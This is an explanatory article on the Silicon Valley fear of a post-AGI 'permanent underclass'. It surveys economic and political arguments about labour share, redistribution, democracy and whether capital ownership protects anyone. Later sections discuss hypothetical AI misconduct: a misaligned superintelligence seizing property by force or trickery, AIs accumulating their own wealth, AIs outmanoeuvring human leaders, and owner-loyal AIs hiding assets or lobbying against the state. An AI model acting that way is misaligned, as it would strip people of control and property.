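# Racing to secure a personal position before AGI, and the fear of a permanent underclass

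## What the fear of a permanent underclass is, and how it spread

"Permanent underclass" is a phrase from the American technology industry for the people who, many there fear, will have no way to rise economically once artificial intelligence has replaced paid human work. Those who hold this view usually warn that people have only a limited number of years to build wealth, after which they will be unable to improve their economic position by earning wages. The best-known wording of the theory comes from the journalist Jasmine Sun's New York Times essay *Silicon Valley Is Bracing for a Permanent Underclass* (2026). According to Sun, its adherents believe that people have "a limited window of time to build wealth", after which the rich will set superintelligent machines to work for them and everyone else will live on "welfare scraps".

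Estimates of the window's length vary. The personal-finance blog Financial Samurai puts it at "five to maybe ten years". Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old start-up founder who dropped out of Stanford, described his peers' mood to Sun by calling this year a human's last chance to take part in innovation. Such countdowns are familiar enough that the blogger Scott Alexander parodied them in the title of a rebuttal on Astral Codex Ten, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*.

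The deadline comes from a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work humans do, at least as well and as cheaply. Many of those who worry also expect superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans in every field, to follow soon after. Economists call the part of a country's income that goes to workers the labour share. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of capital, meaning machines, data centres, software and everything else productive except human labour, along with the financial claims on it. The fear is that if AGI pushes the labour share towards zero, people who own no capital will have no way to earn a living. This is why people want equity, meaning ownership shares in a company or options to buy them, which technology companies often give to staff as part of their pay. They most want equity in frontier AI firms,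 the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The fear of a permanent underclass is in tension with an older worry in Silicon Valley about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would not accept. Anyone who expects the rich to live off superintelligent machines is assuming that the machines will obey their owners.

### From factory workers to software engineers

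The word "underclass" entered American debate in the early 1960s, when the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal used it for people whom economic change had made unemployable. Sun also traces it to that decade, and to factory workers who lost out in the postwar automation boom. Later writers applied it mostly to the urban poor, and City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* says the technology industry has repurposed the term. The older sense still applies. At least 8,000 people in San Francisco live on the streets or in tents, cars and other makeshift shelters, City Journal points out, and their lives are nothing like that of an engineer worried about falling into the underclass.

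The phrase's present meaning took hold during 2025. Pulsar's *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?* (2026), an analysis of social media posts by a company that sells such analyses, found that scattered forums had earlier used the phrase as shorthand for inequality, not firmly tied to AI. Founders and technologists then began using it in conversation, internal emails and group chats. It became a running joke on X, helped by the satirical account @creatine_cycle, which told its readers on New Year's Eve 2025 that 2026 would be their year and that they would join the permanent underclass in 2027.

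In autumn 2025 the San Francisco Standard, a local news site, published the most repeated line about this fear. "This is the last chance to build generational wealth," said Sheridan Clayborne, a young man in the AI start-up scene, who urged people to make money before they became part of the permanent underclass. Clayborne himself was at little risk of poverty. *The Child Prodigy Turned Founder*, MacColl's profile of him for the technology news site The Information, had reported that he made his first million at 17 and had raised $24 million for a lending start-up by 22.

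Weeks later, posts on Facebook, X and LinkedIn attributed a grander version to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. They quoted him as warning that the years between 2025 and 2030 might offer ordinary people their "last major chance" to get rich through technology. Tim Higgins (2026) established in a Wall Street Journal column that Huang never said it. In his actual appearances in those months, Huang often talked about AI as an equalising force. It is unknown whether the forgers had read Clayborne, but they changed the earlier version in three ways. They made the speaker one of the most powerful executives in the industry, gave the window exact dates, and widened the audience from founders to "everyday people".

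Kyle Chayka's column in The New Yorker took the phrase to readers outside the industry. Chayka credited much of the underlying theory to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose long essay *Situational Awareness* came out in June 2024. *Situational Awareness* argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, that automated research would then quickly bring superintelligence, and that the United States should treat this as a national security issue. Aschenbrenner deserves only part of the credit, because the essay gave readers a case for short timelines (the expectation that AGI will arrive within a few years), and so a reason to hurry, but not a theory of social class. Pulsar found no sign that he had ever used the phrase "permanent underclass" in public. He still became a symbol of the idea, partly because he later ran an investment fund that bet on AI.

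Sun's essay followed on 30 April 2026. It took two and a half months and drew on more than 50 interviews with technical researchers, economists and policy experts, according to Sun (2026), in *notes on AI, labor, and China*. Its main finding was that engineers, investors and founders of quite different politics privately expected AI, by default, to destroy many jobs, widen inequality and make it harder for people to move up. Several grew more cheerful once the recorder was on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already said part of this publicly. In an essay that January, he warned of an "unemployed or very-low-wage 'underclass'", made up at first of people with lower intellectual ability and growing as the models improved.

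In May, Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, wrote on X that about 10,000 founders and employees of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had each made well over $20 million in five years, according to The Decoder's *AI made a tiny slice of Silicon Valley filthy rich* (2026). He said everyone else in San Francisco feared they would work a whole career at a good salary, though one under $500,000, and never make that much. The figure of 10,000 deserves little weight because it came from what Das called a "back of the envelope AI calculation", a detail that TechCrunch's *The haves and have nots of the AI gold rush* (2026) included but many retellings dropped. The post spread because readers recognised the fear and resentment it described. Das told Business Insider (2026) that San Francisco residents had thanked him for saying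 publicly what they discussed in private, though others told him to stop whining.

By summer people with different aims were using the phrase. Senator Elizabeth Warren used it to argue for a wealth tax and a tax on AI data centres. In September the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) explained it in *硅谷知名风投A16z合伙人* (2026) as the fate of people who had not got into a frontier AI firm or had failed to use the latest AI tools in their careers. That is a much weaker idea than the original, since someone who doesn't get into OpenAI can still have a job. The article's subject, Anish Acharya of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the notion an absurd and dark fantasy, citing as evidence that each layer of the AI industry has around 20 significant companies and that hospitals still want radiologists. This is a fair answer to the weaker idea, but it has little bearing on a world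 in which machines can do all the work.

### The joke and what people do about it

Sun does not think that most people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe in a permanent underclass. In an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex, *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?* (2026), Sun called the idea a meme and a hyperbole, but said it still changes behaviour, with people in their twenties explaining that they must take a certain job to escape. *The Permanent Grind Class* describes the same pattern across many conversations. People joked about the underclass, then revealed that they had recently begun to work harder than ever before. They reasoned that even a small chance of the theory being true justified the effort.

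Interviews like these show that the belief exists and that some people act on it, but not how many do. Sun's contacts, who include many friends in technology and AI, are not a random sample. Sun thinks the executives who issue the warnings mean them, and points out that both Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, softened their language about jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. If the warnings had been advertising, the executives would have had little reason to soften them then. This is a reasonable argument that they are sincere, but, as Sun also says, sincere people inside a small industry can still share the same mistake.

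Some of the people who spread the idea are selling something. Pulsar's analysis found cryptocurrency promoters who present their coins as the way out, and self-appointed experts who respond to each new model by telling people what to do immediately to avoid the underclass. Others attach the phrase to grievances unrelated to AI, such as having missed the cheap mortgages available before 2022. The mood also extends beyond the AI industry. While travelling in China, where urban youth unemployment has been high for years for reasons other than AI, Sun heard people in their twenties joke about their prospects in strikingly similar ways.

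People respond by saving, investing or choosing jobs now so that they end up on the winning side of the change, which can be called personal positioning. Some founders work from nine in the morning to nine at night, six days a week, a schedule known as 996. Das described workers who ask whether to start a company, whether it is too late to join Anthropic or OpenAI, and which stock will rise tenfold. They demand more pay and change employers more readily. Financial Samurai links young people's bets on cryptocurrencies and meme coins to the same sense that time is running out. A few people draw the opposite conclusion from the same forecast. Elon Musk has suggested that people need not save for retirement, because AI will make goods so abundant that savings "won't matter".

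Das described a scramble but advised patience, which is hard to practise if the opportunity will be gone in two years. He told Business Insider that the biggest winners of the AI boom were people who had been doing research since 2013 or 2014, when their skills were not in fashion.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who talk about escaping the permanent underclass are claiming that jobs will vanish, that economic positions will then freeze, and that individuals can protect themselves by acting now on their own. Each claim can be true without the next, and each rests on a different kind of evidence.

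The underclass theory depends on something close to full automation, the point at which production no longer needs human labour. Amodei has predicted that half of entry-level white-collar jobs may disappear by 2030, which would hurt a great many people, but they could still look for other work. Sun reports that most economists and AI experts do not expect near-full automation, though they disagree about the long run. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks no human job is safe once AI outperforms people at everything, while David Autor of MIT expects new industries to keep appearing as people find new things to want. Sun suspects that the AI industry generalises too freely from programming. Programming is unusually easy to automate compared with nursing or sales, because there is a vast public stock of code to train on, most of the context is inside the computer,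 and anyone can check whether a program runs.

*The permanent underclass*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if AI takes people's jobs, lock-in would follow, a state in which people's relative wealth or power can no longer change much. At present money does not reliably buy results, so a talented group with little of it can beat a rich company, which is why start-ups exist. When AI labour is cheaper than human labour and an owner can buy as much of it as they can afford, talent would no longer make up for a lack of capital. People would also lose their earnings from work, which are now the main route from one class to another. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have made a similar argument.

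This reasoning assumes that governments will not redistribute wealth and that those now at the top will stay there. Both assumptions can be disputed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Sun that whether an underclass forms is "basically a societal choice". Taxes or public ownership could redistribute wealth even if wages could not. On the second assumption, *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* (2026), by the Chinese commentary account Gelong (格隆), compares today's elites to Europe's landed aristocrats before the First World War and argues that AI is eroding the privileged information, control of distribution and organisational size they depend on.

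Even if jobs vanish and positions freeze, an engineer who works harder will not necessarily be safe. Sun told the 80,000 Hours podcast that most people in the world cannot get out of the underclass by taking a job at OpenAI. If Das's figure of 10,000 is anywhere near right, the winners so far amount to roughly one in 17,000 American workers. Financial Samurai, which takes the closing window seriously, concedes that for someone starting a career the odds of building enough wealth in five years are "impossibly low". Where the fear is about relative position, one person's rise pushes others down, so the underclass would not shrink even if everyone worked harder. Keeping wealth also depends on a society that protects it. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, warned in March 2026 that nobody in the industry would make money if the country "blows up" politically.

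Someone who accepts the first two claims and rejects the third has reason to support Warren's taxes but no reason to work a 72-hour week. The race depends on the third claim, which its participants argue for least.

### Hedging or joining the winning side

Scholars of international politics call it bandwagoning when a weak state joins the side it expects to win, for safety or reward, instead of resisting it. Some of the conduct Sun describes looks similar. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told her that people take AI jobs because they see few other chances to make money in the future, even when they find it distasteful to profit from a technology that "may literally kill everyone". The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, have written that "the only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for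 others to do it. But Qureshi, in notes on Sun's interview for 80,000 Hours, lists optimism about humanity and a belief that the technology is inevitable as motives alongside the wish to secure one's own future. A few builders hope that machines, not humans, will end up running the world.

An accountant who buys shares in AI companies because AI may destroy accounting is making an ordinary hedge, since the shares should pay off if the salary disappears. The accountant owes the companies no loyalty and can still vote for strict regulation. An engineer who joins a frontier AI firm despite thinking its product is dangerous goes further, by contributing skill and effort to the side that seems likely to win. The engineer also holds equity that may lose value if the public slows that side down.

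Equity is a claim that companies, courts and governments enforce, and a misaligned AI that had taken control would have no evident reason to honour it. A person who races for shares is therefore betting that at least some humans stay in charge. The race is a poor way to side with AI itself, but it may still be early bandwagoning with the people who own the AI. It is unclear whether someone who has learned to back the likely winner for their own safety would stop doing so if that winner were no longer human.

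## The case that most people will still have work, income or a vote

People would fall into a permanent underclass only if they lost their paid work, had no other adequate income and lacked the political power to demand one. Most critics of the theory dispute only one of these conditions. Even if an economist is wrong to expect jobs to last, most people might still be fine because they own a few shares or their government supports them.

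### Jobs in which a human is part of the product

Trammell and Patel's economic case for lock-in, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, is that nearly all income will go to the owners of machines once machines can replace workers everywhere. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) replied in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that labour's share of income would fall to roughly zero only under narrow conditions. Either machines would have to become perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task in which a human had even a relative advantage, or capital would have to grow without limit until wages were trivial beside it.

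Albrecht doubts that capital would accumulate indefinitely. Investors build another machine only if it earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward savers for waiting. That reward might need to be 3 to 5% a year. Fast progress increases the loss of value, because next year's chips make this year's obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, every new machine must earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist. Once the return drops below that, capital stops accumulating. The capital share might then settle at 60 or 70%, about double its historical level, and employers would still be paying wages.

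This is a good argument against a labour share of zero, but the fear doesn't require the share to fall that far. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell points out that a labour share below 5%, or one collected mostly by a few star entertainers, would have much the same consequences for inheritance and influence as a share of zero. The 33% hurdle would also fall if progress slowed, because machines would take longer to become obsolete.

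Average pay can rise even as labour's share of output falls. The average hourly wage is output per hour multiplied by labour's share. If automation raises output from $100 to $150 an hour while labour's share drops from 60% to 50%, the wage rises from $60 to $75. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, fitted a model of this trade-off to data from the United States and eleven other industrialised countries. They estimated that a further fall in the labour share would raise average wages in all twelve, and that the falling share accounted for about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

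These estimates come from economies in which machines still needed workers. In the same model, a labour share of zero means a wage of zero, so further falls in the share must eventually lower wages. The model also assumes competitive markets. If the labour share falls because a few dominant firms can charge more or pay workers less, wages fall too. This is a serious caveat for the AI industry, which has so few frontier firms.

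Economists disagree about what a worker could earn under full automation. Some, including Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because each specialises in what it does relatively well. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, a reply to Krier, objects that sufficiently cheap and capable AI would still push wages towards zero. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) modelled an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. In his model, wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker. Humans may keep some inessential work, but labour's share of income still goes to zero.

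A stronger argument that jobs will survive is that customers sometimes want a human to do the work. People who buy concert tickets are paying partly to see a human perform, so a robot that played equally well would not be a full substitute. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that people will keep preferring human podcasters, artists and lovers, and that this preference will support an economy of its own. He also notes that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% did two centuries later. New kinds of work replaced farming, most of which no one could have imagined beforehand.

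In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, describes how the same thing could happen again. Imas argues that automation makes standard goods cheap, which leaves people with more money. They don't spend it proportionally on more of everything, because they want only so much food or furniture. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services to changes in what people wanted as they grew richer. Spending should therefore move towards what Imas calls the relational sector, which includes nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare, hospitality, crafts and other work in which a person's attention is part of the value. Services of this kind already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

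Imas and Graelin Mandel tested part of this by having people bid for art prints. Human-made art gained 44% in value when there was one copy instead of many, while AI-made art gained 21%. Imas infers that buyers see anything made with AI as endlessly reproducible, whatever the seller tells them. That is plausible, but art is an unusually favourable case, and the experiment measured the value of exclusivity, not whether a patient would pay more for a human nurse.

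Trammell, who doubts that the relational sector will save the labour share, has nevertheless shown how powerful the effect could be. Suppose that people get satisfaction u from machine-made goods, K, and human services, L, as follows:

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so the people in this example have no strong taste for human services. But the number of machines can grow while the number of workers stays fixed, and each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the last. Prices depend on how much satisfaction the next unit adds. If L stays at 1, human services take about 9% of all spending when K is 1, about half when K is 5, and about 99% when K is 10. By then, machine-made goods are so plentiful that they cost almost nothing, and people spend nearly all their money on human services.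 *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, discusses a similar thought experiment in which capital becomes as abundant as air and earns nothing. The post uses it to expose weak assumptions, not as a forecast, and concludes that it is premature to expect labour's share of income to approach zero.

Trammell expects the effect to fail in practice because the formula leaves out new inventions. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and the share of spending that goes to singers is still close to zero. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP. AI would speed up the invention of new products.

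Human services also take up the customer's time. As machine-made entertainment improves, people give up more by spending an evening with a human performer, and might not go even if the ticket were free. Some very rich people would also rather own more data centres or rockets than hire more dancers. Because they save the most, they would end up with most of the wealth, and the economy would increasingly produce what they want.

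When Imas and Trammell debated the question on a podcast with Patel in June 2026, Imas rejected the comparison with performers in favor of a doctor whose patients still want to hear the diagnosis from a human after machines have taken over the doctor's other tasks. Imas also conceded that economists lack the data to settle the matter, because they have not measured how much people would pay to keep a human in each kind of service. The theory fails if people would pay very little, or if they would pay extra for a human in only a few jobs.

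Some historical evidence goes against Imas's view. The economist Joachim Hubmer found that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, as Imas would predict. But as the country grew richer, labour's share of income fell, because businesses kept finding new uses for capital. Imas would have a stronger case if spending on human services grew faster than spending on new AI products over several years, and if wages in those services rose too. Wages matter because displaced office workers would be competing for the same caring and hospitality jobs. Something similar happened to American telephone operators between 1920 and 1940, when machines took over their work. Imas told Patel that most found other jobs, but at lower pay.

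Imas limits the argument to rich countries and is more worried about poorer ones that depend on exporting standard goods. Even in rich countries, the argument offers little comfort to people who fear never catching up with shareholders. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may shrink, and Trammell thinks wages may rise even as that share collapses. People could have jobs and better pay than today while falling permanently further behind owners.

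### If the losers are rich too

Scott Alexander has mostly argued that such a gap would matter less than people fear. In early 2025 he responded to *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which warned that labour-replacing AI would weaken society's reasons to care about people and entrench those already in power. His reply on Astral Codex Ten, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, gives eight reasons to doubt that the distribution of wealth would stay fixed or that it would matter much if it did.

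Some of these are not comforting. AI might kill everyone, or disrupt the world so much that property becomes meaningless. Governments might tax the largest fortunes, which Alexander thinks "pretty likely", or the rich might have so many children that their fortunes are split among many heirs. The galaxy has 400 billion stars and there are only 3,000 billionaires today, so if people settled it, most might never meet anyone much richer than themselves.

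Differences in thrift could also matter more than the old class divide. Suppose investments grew a thousandfold in a year and everyone received a basic income of $50,000. Someone who invested half of it would have $25 million the next year, while a friend who spent it all would have only the next payment. Finally, goods might become so plentiful that there was little left to buy except prestige items, or people might move into virtual worlds and live there as they pleased. Taxation is the only item on the list that governments already know how to do, and Alexander admits that much of the list is science fiction.

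Alexander's later essay, about "permanent moon ownership", considered how badly off the losers would be. Amodei has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, so Alexander told his anxious readers that if Amodei came to own galaxies, they would at worst own a terraformed moon in one of them. Many readers disliked the example. Alexander thought the tone had been wrong and restated the argument with numbers in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*.

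If AI does not transform the economy, human work keeps its value and the underclass never forms. If the economy grows a hundredfold, someone with $25,000 in stocks now would have $2.5 million. People who own no stock could live as well as they do today if 1% of all wealth reached them, or 0.0001% if the economy grew a millionfold. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

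The sums are right, but they depend on the small investor keeping the $25,000 through any years of unemployment, shares on the public market growing as fast as the economy, and the things people need becoming cheaper. Alexander concedes that people in the first industries to be automated "may have a very bad time" before growth arrives, and recommends having savings for that period. Some necessities may not become cheaper. Machines cannot make more land near a city, and Imas expects that land, energy and computing power may absorb a great deal of income. Even someone who owned more gadgets than a billionaire does today could therefore struggle to pay the rent.

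Alexander's biggest assumption is that the wealthy will share some of their wealth with people who have nothing to offer in return. Amodei's pledge is not legally binding, and today's taxes come from societies where the rich still need workers. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that in such a wealthy world a very small tax would let everyone live in luxury. But once people without capital have no leverage, Zvi argues, any support they receive is charity, even when a government pays it. The low cost makes the wealthy more likely to be generous but does not guarantee that they will be.

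Alexander is more convincing about the personal race. The main difference between an AI company's employees and other people is that the employees own its stock, and anyone can buy shares in Google, or in Amazon and Microsoft, which hold stakes in AI companies. Alexander thinks that going from a six-figure to an eight-figure fortune before the transition would buy little except pride. Thompson thinks pride matters a good deal, because people judge their lives by comparison and social media now lets them compare themselves with strangers on private jets. Power is a bigger problem for Alexander's argument, since a few people who owned most of the economy could probably influence elections, laws and the press. Alexander takes oligarchy seriously, but replies that starting another software company would not get anyone into the ruling class, and that people who fear oligarchy should work to prevent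 it.

### Whether votes still count when work does not

Krier objects that people who talk of a permanent underclass treat ownership of capital as the only thing that decides who gets what, when laws and elections do too. Rich countries already support many people who do not work, including children, pensioners and people with disabilities. Pensioners cannot go on strike, but politicians are often afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote.

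Voters might demand more redistribution as machines took over work. Alexander suspects that people who oppose wealth taxes today would feel differently if immortal, unemployed plutocrats ruled over them. Imas cites the political scientist Andy Hall's observation that a two-point rise in unemployment can transform a country's politics, and recalls how quickly governments paid out money during the Covid pandemic. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Centre for Democracy and Technology, told Transformer, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, that severe economic disruption often provokes popular resistance. But Imas points out that a slow decline may be more dangerous. If workers drift into worse jobs over twenty years, there may never be an emergency that forces politicians to act.

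This assumes that voters keep their power, which an influential theory of democracy gives reasons to doubt. Garfinkel, in *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), summarises work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who explain democracy partly by what elites stand to lose from it. In farming societies the elite owned land, which a popular government could easily divide among the poor, so landowners had reason to resist elections. Industrialists had less to fear, because a factory is harder to divide and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. They also profited from educated workers, so they could accept taxes for schools.

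Democracy became less threatening to elites at the same time as refusing reform became more dangerous. Workers lived close together in cities, where they could organise and stop production by striking. Mass armies depended on ordinary men, who could resist conscription or turn their weapons on the government.

Garfinkel argues that full automation would remove most of these pressures. Strikes and draft resistance would achieve nothing, and a government could put down protests with machines. Owners of fully automated companies would also have more to lose from elections, because a large population living on welfare payments might vote to take much of their wealth, and redistributing it would disrupt production less than it does now. The Princeton political scientist Carles Boix argues that democracy is possible only when people expect to gain more from accepting elections, even ones they lose,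 than from living under an authoritarian regime. These owners might decide that accepting elections is no longer the better option for them.

This is a serious objection to Krier, but a weaker reason to panic now. Garfinkel expects democracy to recede within several centuries, not by 2030, and admits that the theory leaves out culture and cannot explain many historical cases. Governments with long democratic traditions may keep paying pensions and benefits well after the original economic reasons for them have gone. That could give voters time to secure their position, though a lead of a few decades would not make that position permanent.

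Countries that live off minerals offer a rough preview of an economy with AGI, because their governments can raise money without needing many workers. Autor and Kausik note that monarchs or a few oligarchs often control such countries, which tend to have wide gaps in wealth and poor records of democratic freedom. They cite Norway as an exception, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a public fund. It was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a loss of workers' economic leverage if they are in place first. But Norwegian companies and public services still need Norwegian workers, so Norway doesn't show what happens when nobody's labour is worth much.

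Even a willing government would have to choose its taxes carefully. Albrecht warns that while people still earn wages, a tax on capital could make them poorer, because savers would invest less and workers would be less productive with fewer machines. That is mainly an argument about which tax to use. Albrecht notes that governments could tax consumption or land instead, as the economist Basil Halperin has also suggested.

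City Journal raises a different concern, that paying people who do not work could itself produce an underclass in the older sense of the word. It points to higher rates of drug use and crime among people without jobs today. But those people are jobless in a society organised around work, often because of problems that make it hard to hold a job, so the rates are weak evidence of how people would live if hardly anyone worked. Dependence is a stronger worry, as Imas told Patel, because someone who lives on a government cheque and cannot earn a wage is at the mercy of whoever wins the next election.

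*Against the permanent underclass* accepts that an unhappy underclass will probably emerge for a time, but asks how the capitalists would make themselves a permanent ruling elite. Garfinkel would answer that machines could protect them, since a government that no longer needs human soldiers has less reason to fear a revolt. The automation of police and armies is therefore important to watch. If governments raised benefits for workers displaced by AI, and kept benefits high after those workers had lost the power to strike, that would be evidence for Krier's side. Garfinkel's side would be strengthened if governments cut benefits as wage-tax revenue fell, even though companies were earning more than ever.

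## The case that owning capital will protect no one

Alexander and Krier reassure people who lose the race. Bleaker critics argue that the winners will lose too, because a share is worth something only while somebody with power enforces the holder's claim. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher at Charles University in Prague, points out in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) that a property right is often just a row in a database run by a state or a company, backed by the state's monopoly on violence. He complains that economists assume secure property at the start of their models, and so implicitly assume an answer to who will govern.

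Owning capital could fail to protect shareholders if a state seized their shares, if they kept the shares but gradually lost control of the economy, or if a misaligned AI took over. Critics often conflate these threats, even though a state that seizes AI companies needs their AI to obey it, which an AI that takes over would not do.

### A state that no longer needs owners

The blogger Fernando Borretti describes such a seizure in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (2026). He assumes without argument that AGI will arrive, and expects companies to have replaced most of their workers by 2036 or sooner. In his scenario, a few people may still earn money by putting a human face on a service or taking the legal blame for a machine's mistakes, but no career offers advancement. Businesses still have customers because the government taxes what the machines produce and pays welfare, which people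 spend on food and rent.

Borretti pictures this society as a pyramid. AIs and robots at the base do the work. The state at the top enforces property rights, so it can also change them. In the middle is a thin layer of shareholders whom neither the machines nor the state needs. Even the chief executives among them are only ceremonial, since an AI that can do all mental work can also run a company.

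Then a major war begins. The government wants the owners' factories and aircraft, and the owners sue. It arrests them and takes their shares. The next day, generals and members of Congress are on the board of Raytheon, an arms manufacturer, and the AI that runs the company goes back to building missiles. The usual argument against confiscation is that people stop working and investing if they expect the state to take the proceeds. Borretti replies that obedient AIs would keep working anyway, like bees after a beekeeper has taken their honey.

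That answers the usual argument only if the state has also stopped relying on voluntary investment. If new data centres still depended on human savers or foreign lenders, one large confiscation would scare those investors away from the next project. The AIs would also have to obey the state rather than their owners. An AI loyal to its owner might hide assets abroad or lobby against the seizure long before soldiers arrived.

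Borretti regards the political weakness of the rich as the crux, and admits that he probably won't convince readers of it in one post. One piece of evidence against him is a remark by the investor Paul Graham, which Zvi quotes. Graham used to say that technology billionaires did not try to convert their wealth into political power, and he no longer feels able to say so. Billionaires who controlled the government before they became economically useless would have less to fear from it. But this would protect only a few people at the very top, because an engineer with $20 million in shares has no such influence.

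Companies and factions, as well as governments, could confiscate capital. If one company or faction got far ahead in AI, it might shut down its competitors' systems to protect its lead, which would make the competitors' shares worthless. New rulers who were unsure of their hold on power would also have reason to go after other rich people, who could fund an opposition. Staff at the winning company might do better, but the lead in AI has changed too often for anyone to be sure which company that will be.

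In Borretti's last step, the officials who seized the companies lose power themselves. Human leaders need sleep and have only a fraction of their AIs' knowledge, so an AI could organise a counter-attack before they woke up. States that let AI make more of their decisions would therefore defeat states that insisted on human approval. Eventually presidents and generals would be choosing from options drawn up by AIs that could already predict their choices. Borretti does not expect democracy's good record against dictatorship to prevent this, because those contests were all between humans, whereas he compares the future one to a democracy of apes fighting an autocracy of humans.

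This step requires rivalry so severe that countries with human leaders cannot survive. Today weak countries survive beside strong ones, often because conquering them would do the conqueror more harm than good. Nuclear weapons deter many attacks, and governments could agree to keep humans in charge of certain decisions. A country could also let AI run its air defences while parliament still controls the budget. Human rule may therefore last longer than Borretti expects, but that would not help shareholders whose government had already taken everything they owned.

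### Losing control while keeping the shares

Owners could lose control of the economy even if nobody confiscated anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence the economy, culture and the state deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and also simply because these systems need them. Shops sell coffee that ordinary people can afford because ordinary people earn wages, and they earn wages because employers need their work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is equal to about 70% of GDP. People easily overlook the influence that comes from being needed because they have never seen an economy without it.

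Competition could remove human control. A company whose managers check every decision will be slower than one that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments, so managers will check less and less. Governments competing with one another face similar pressure. This could happen even if every AI does exactly what its user asks. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend some of the proceeds on lobbying and advertising, which makes it harder for voters to slow the process down.

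Kulveit and colleagues also see a danger in the obvious remedy, state redistribution. If governments get their revenue from AI companies and citizens live on government payments, the state has economic leverage over its citizens, who no longer have any over it. That is a problem for Krier's hope that elections will protect people without capital, and for shareholders, who also need a government that still has some reason to listen to them.

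The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer while AI systems make more and more of the decisions and most economic activity stops serving human purposes. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, or because companies stop maintaining the supply chains that humans depend on. Shares could keep their owners comfortable in the first case, but in the second they would help only if their value rose faster than the prices of food and housing.

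People could become richer and lose control at the same time. Suppose humans start out owning all wealth, and in every period the economy doubles while their share falls by a tenth. After seven periods the economy is 128 times larger and humans own about 48% of it, so they are 61 times richer. After 44 periods they are far richer still but own less than 1% of the economy, although nobody has stolen anything.

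Humans' share of wealth might fall because AIs would understand new industries better than human investors and keep some of the gains from each deal. The fastest growth might also take place in private companies that ordinary investors could not buy into, much as landowners once missed out on the growth of factories. Owning shares would not give people much control either, because managers already know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers would widen that gap.

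All this assumes that AIs can build up wealth of their own, whether or not the law allows it. If they remained tools and all their profits went to human owners, the human share would not fall. Zvi argues that AIs would find it difficult to do business without property rights, but that if they had those rights they would end up owning all the capital, even if the law protected what humans had. Governments could forbid AIs to own assets or to act on their own behalf. Companies might not resist such a rule very hard, since customers have little reason to pay for AI that works for itself.

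*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these gradual scenarios for also assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. A war, a financial crash or a revolt could interrupt this process and give people a chance to change course, but it could also wipe out their investments.

### An AI that does not recognise the owner

The third and simplest threat is that a superintelligence with its own goals could take people's property by force or trick them into signing it away legally. *On Owning Galaxies*, a LessWrong post, makes this case and mocks the idea that people will one day be able to exchange OpenAI shares for galaxies. It argues that property has always depended on power. The Aztecs were rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction,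 made the same point in a remark that Zvi quotes. He compared trusting in property rights to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

The post adds that a benevolent superintelligence might not honour the shares either. If it cared about everyone, it would have no obvious reason to preserve the existing distribution of wealth. Shares might then be worthless in the best future as well as the worst, though people would hardly need them in the best one.

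In a reply in the comments on the post, Scott Alexander agrees that if AI is misaligned, "obviously nobody gets anything". But he thinks there is a strong possibility that developers will succeed in making AI follow a written specification, as they are already trying to do. Such a document might require a model to serve its users, obey national law and defer to a corporate board, but it would not require a superintelligence to redistribute the world's wealth. Money could keep its value because the people in charge were rich and had little time to design a new system.

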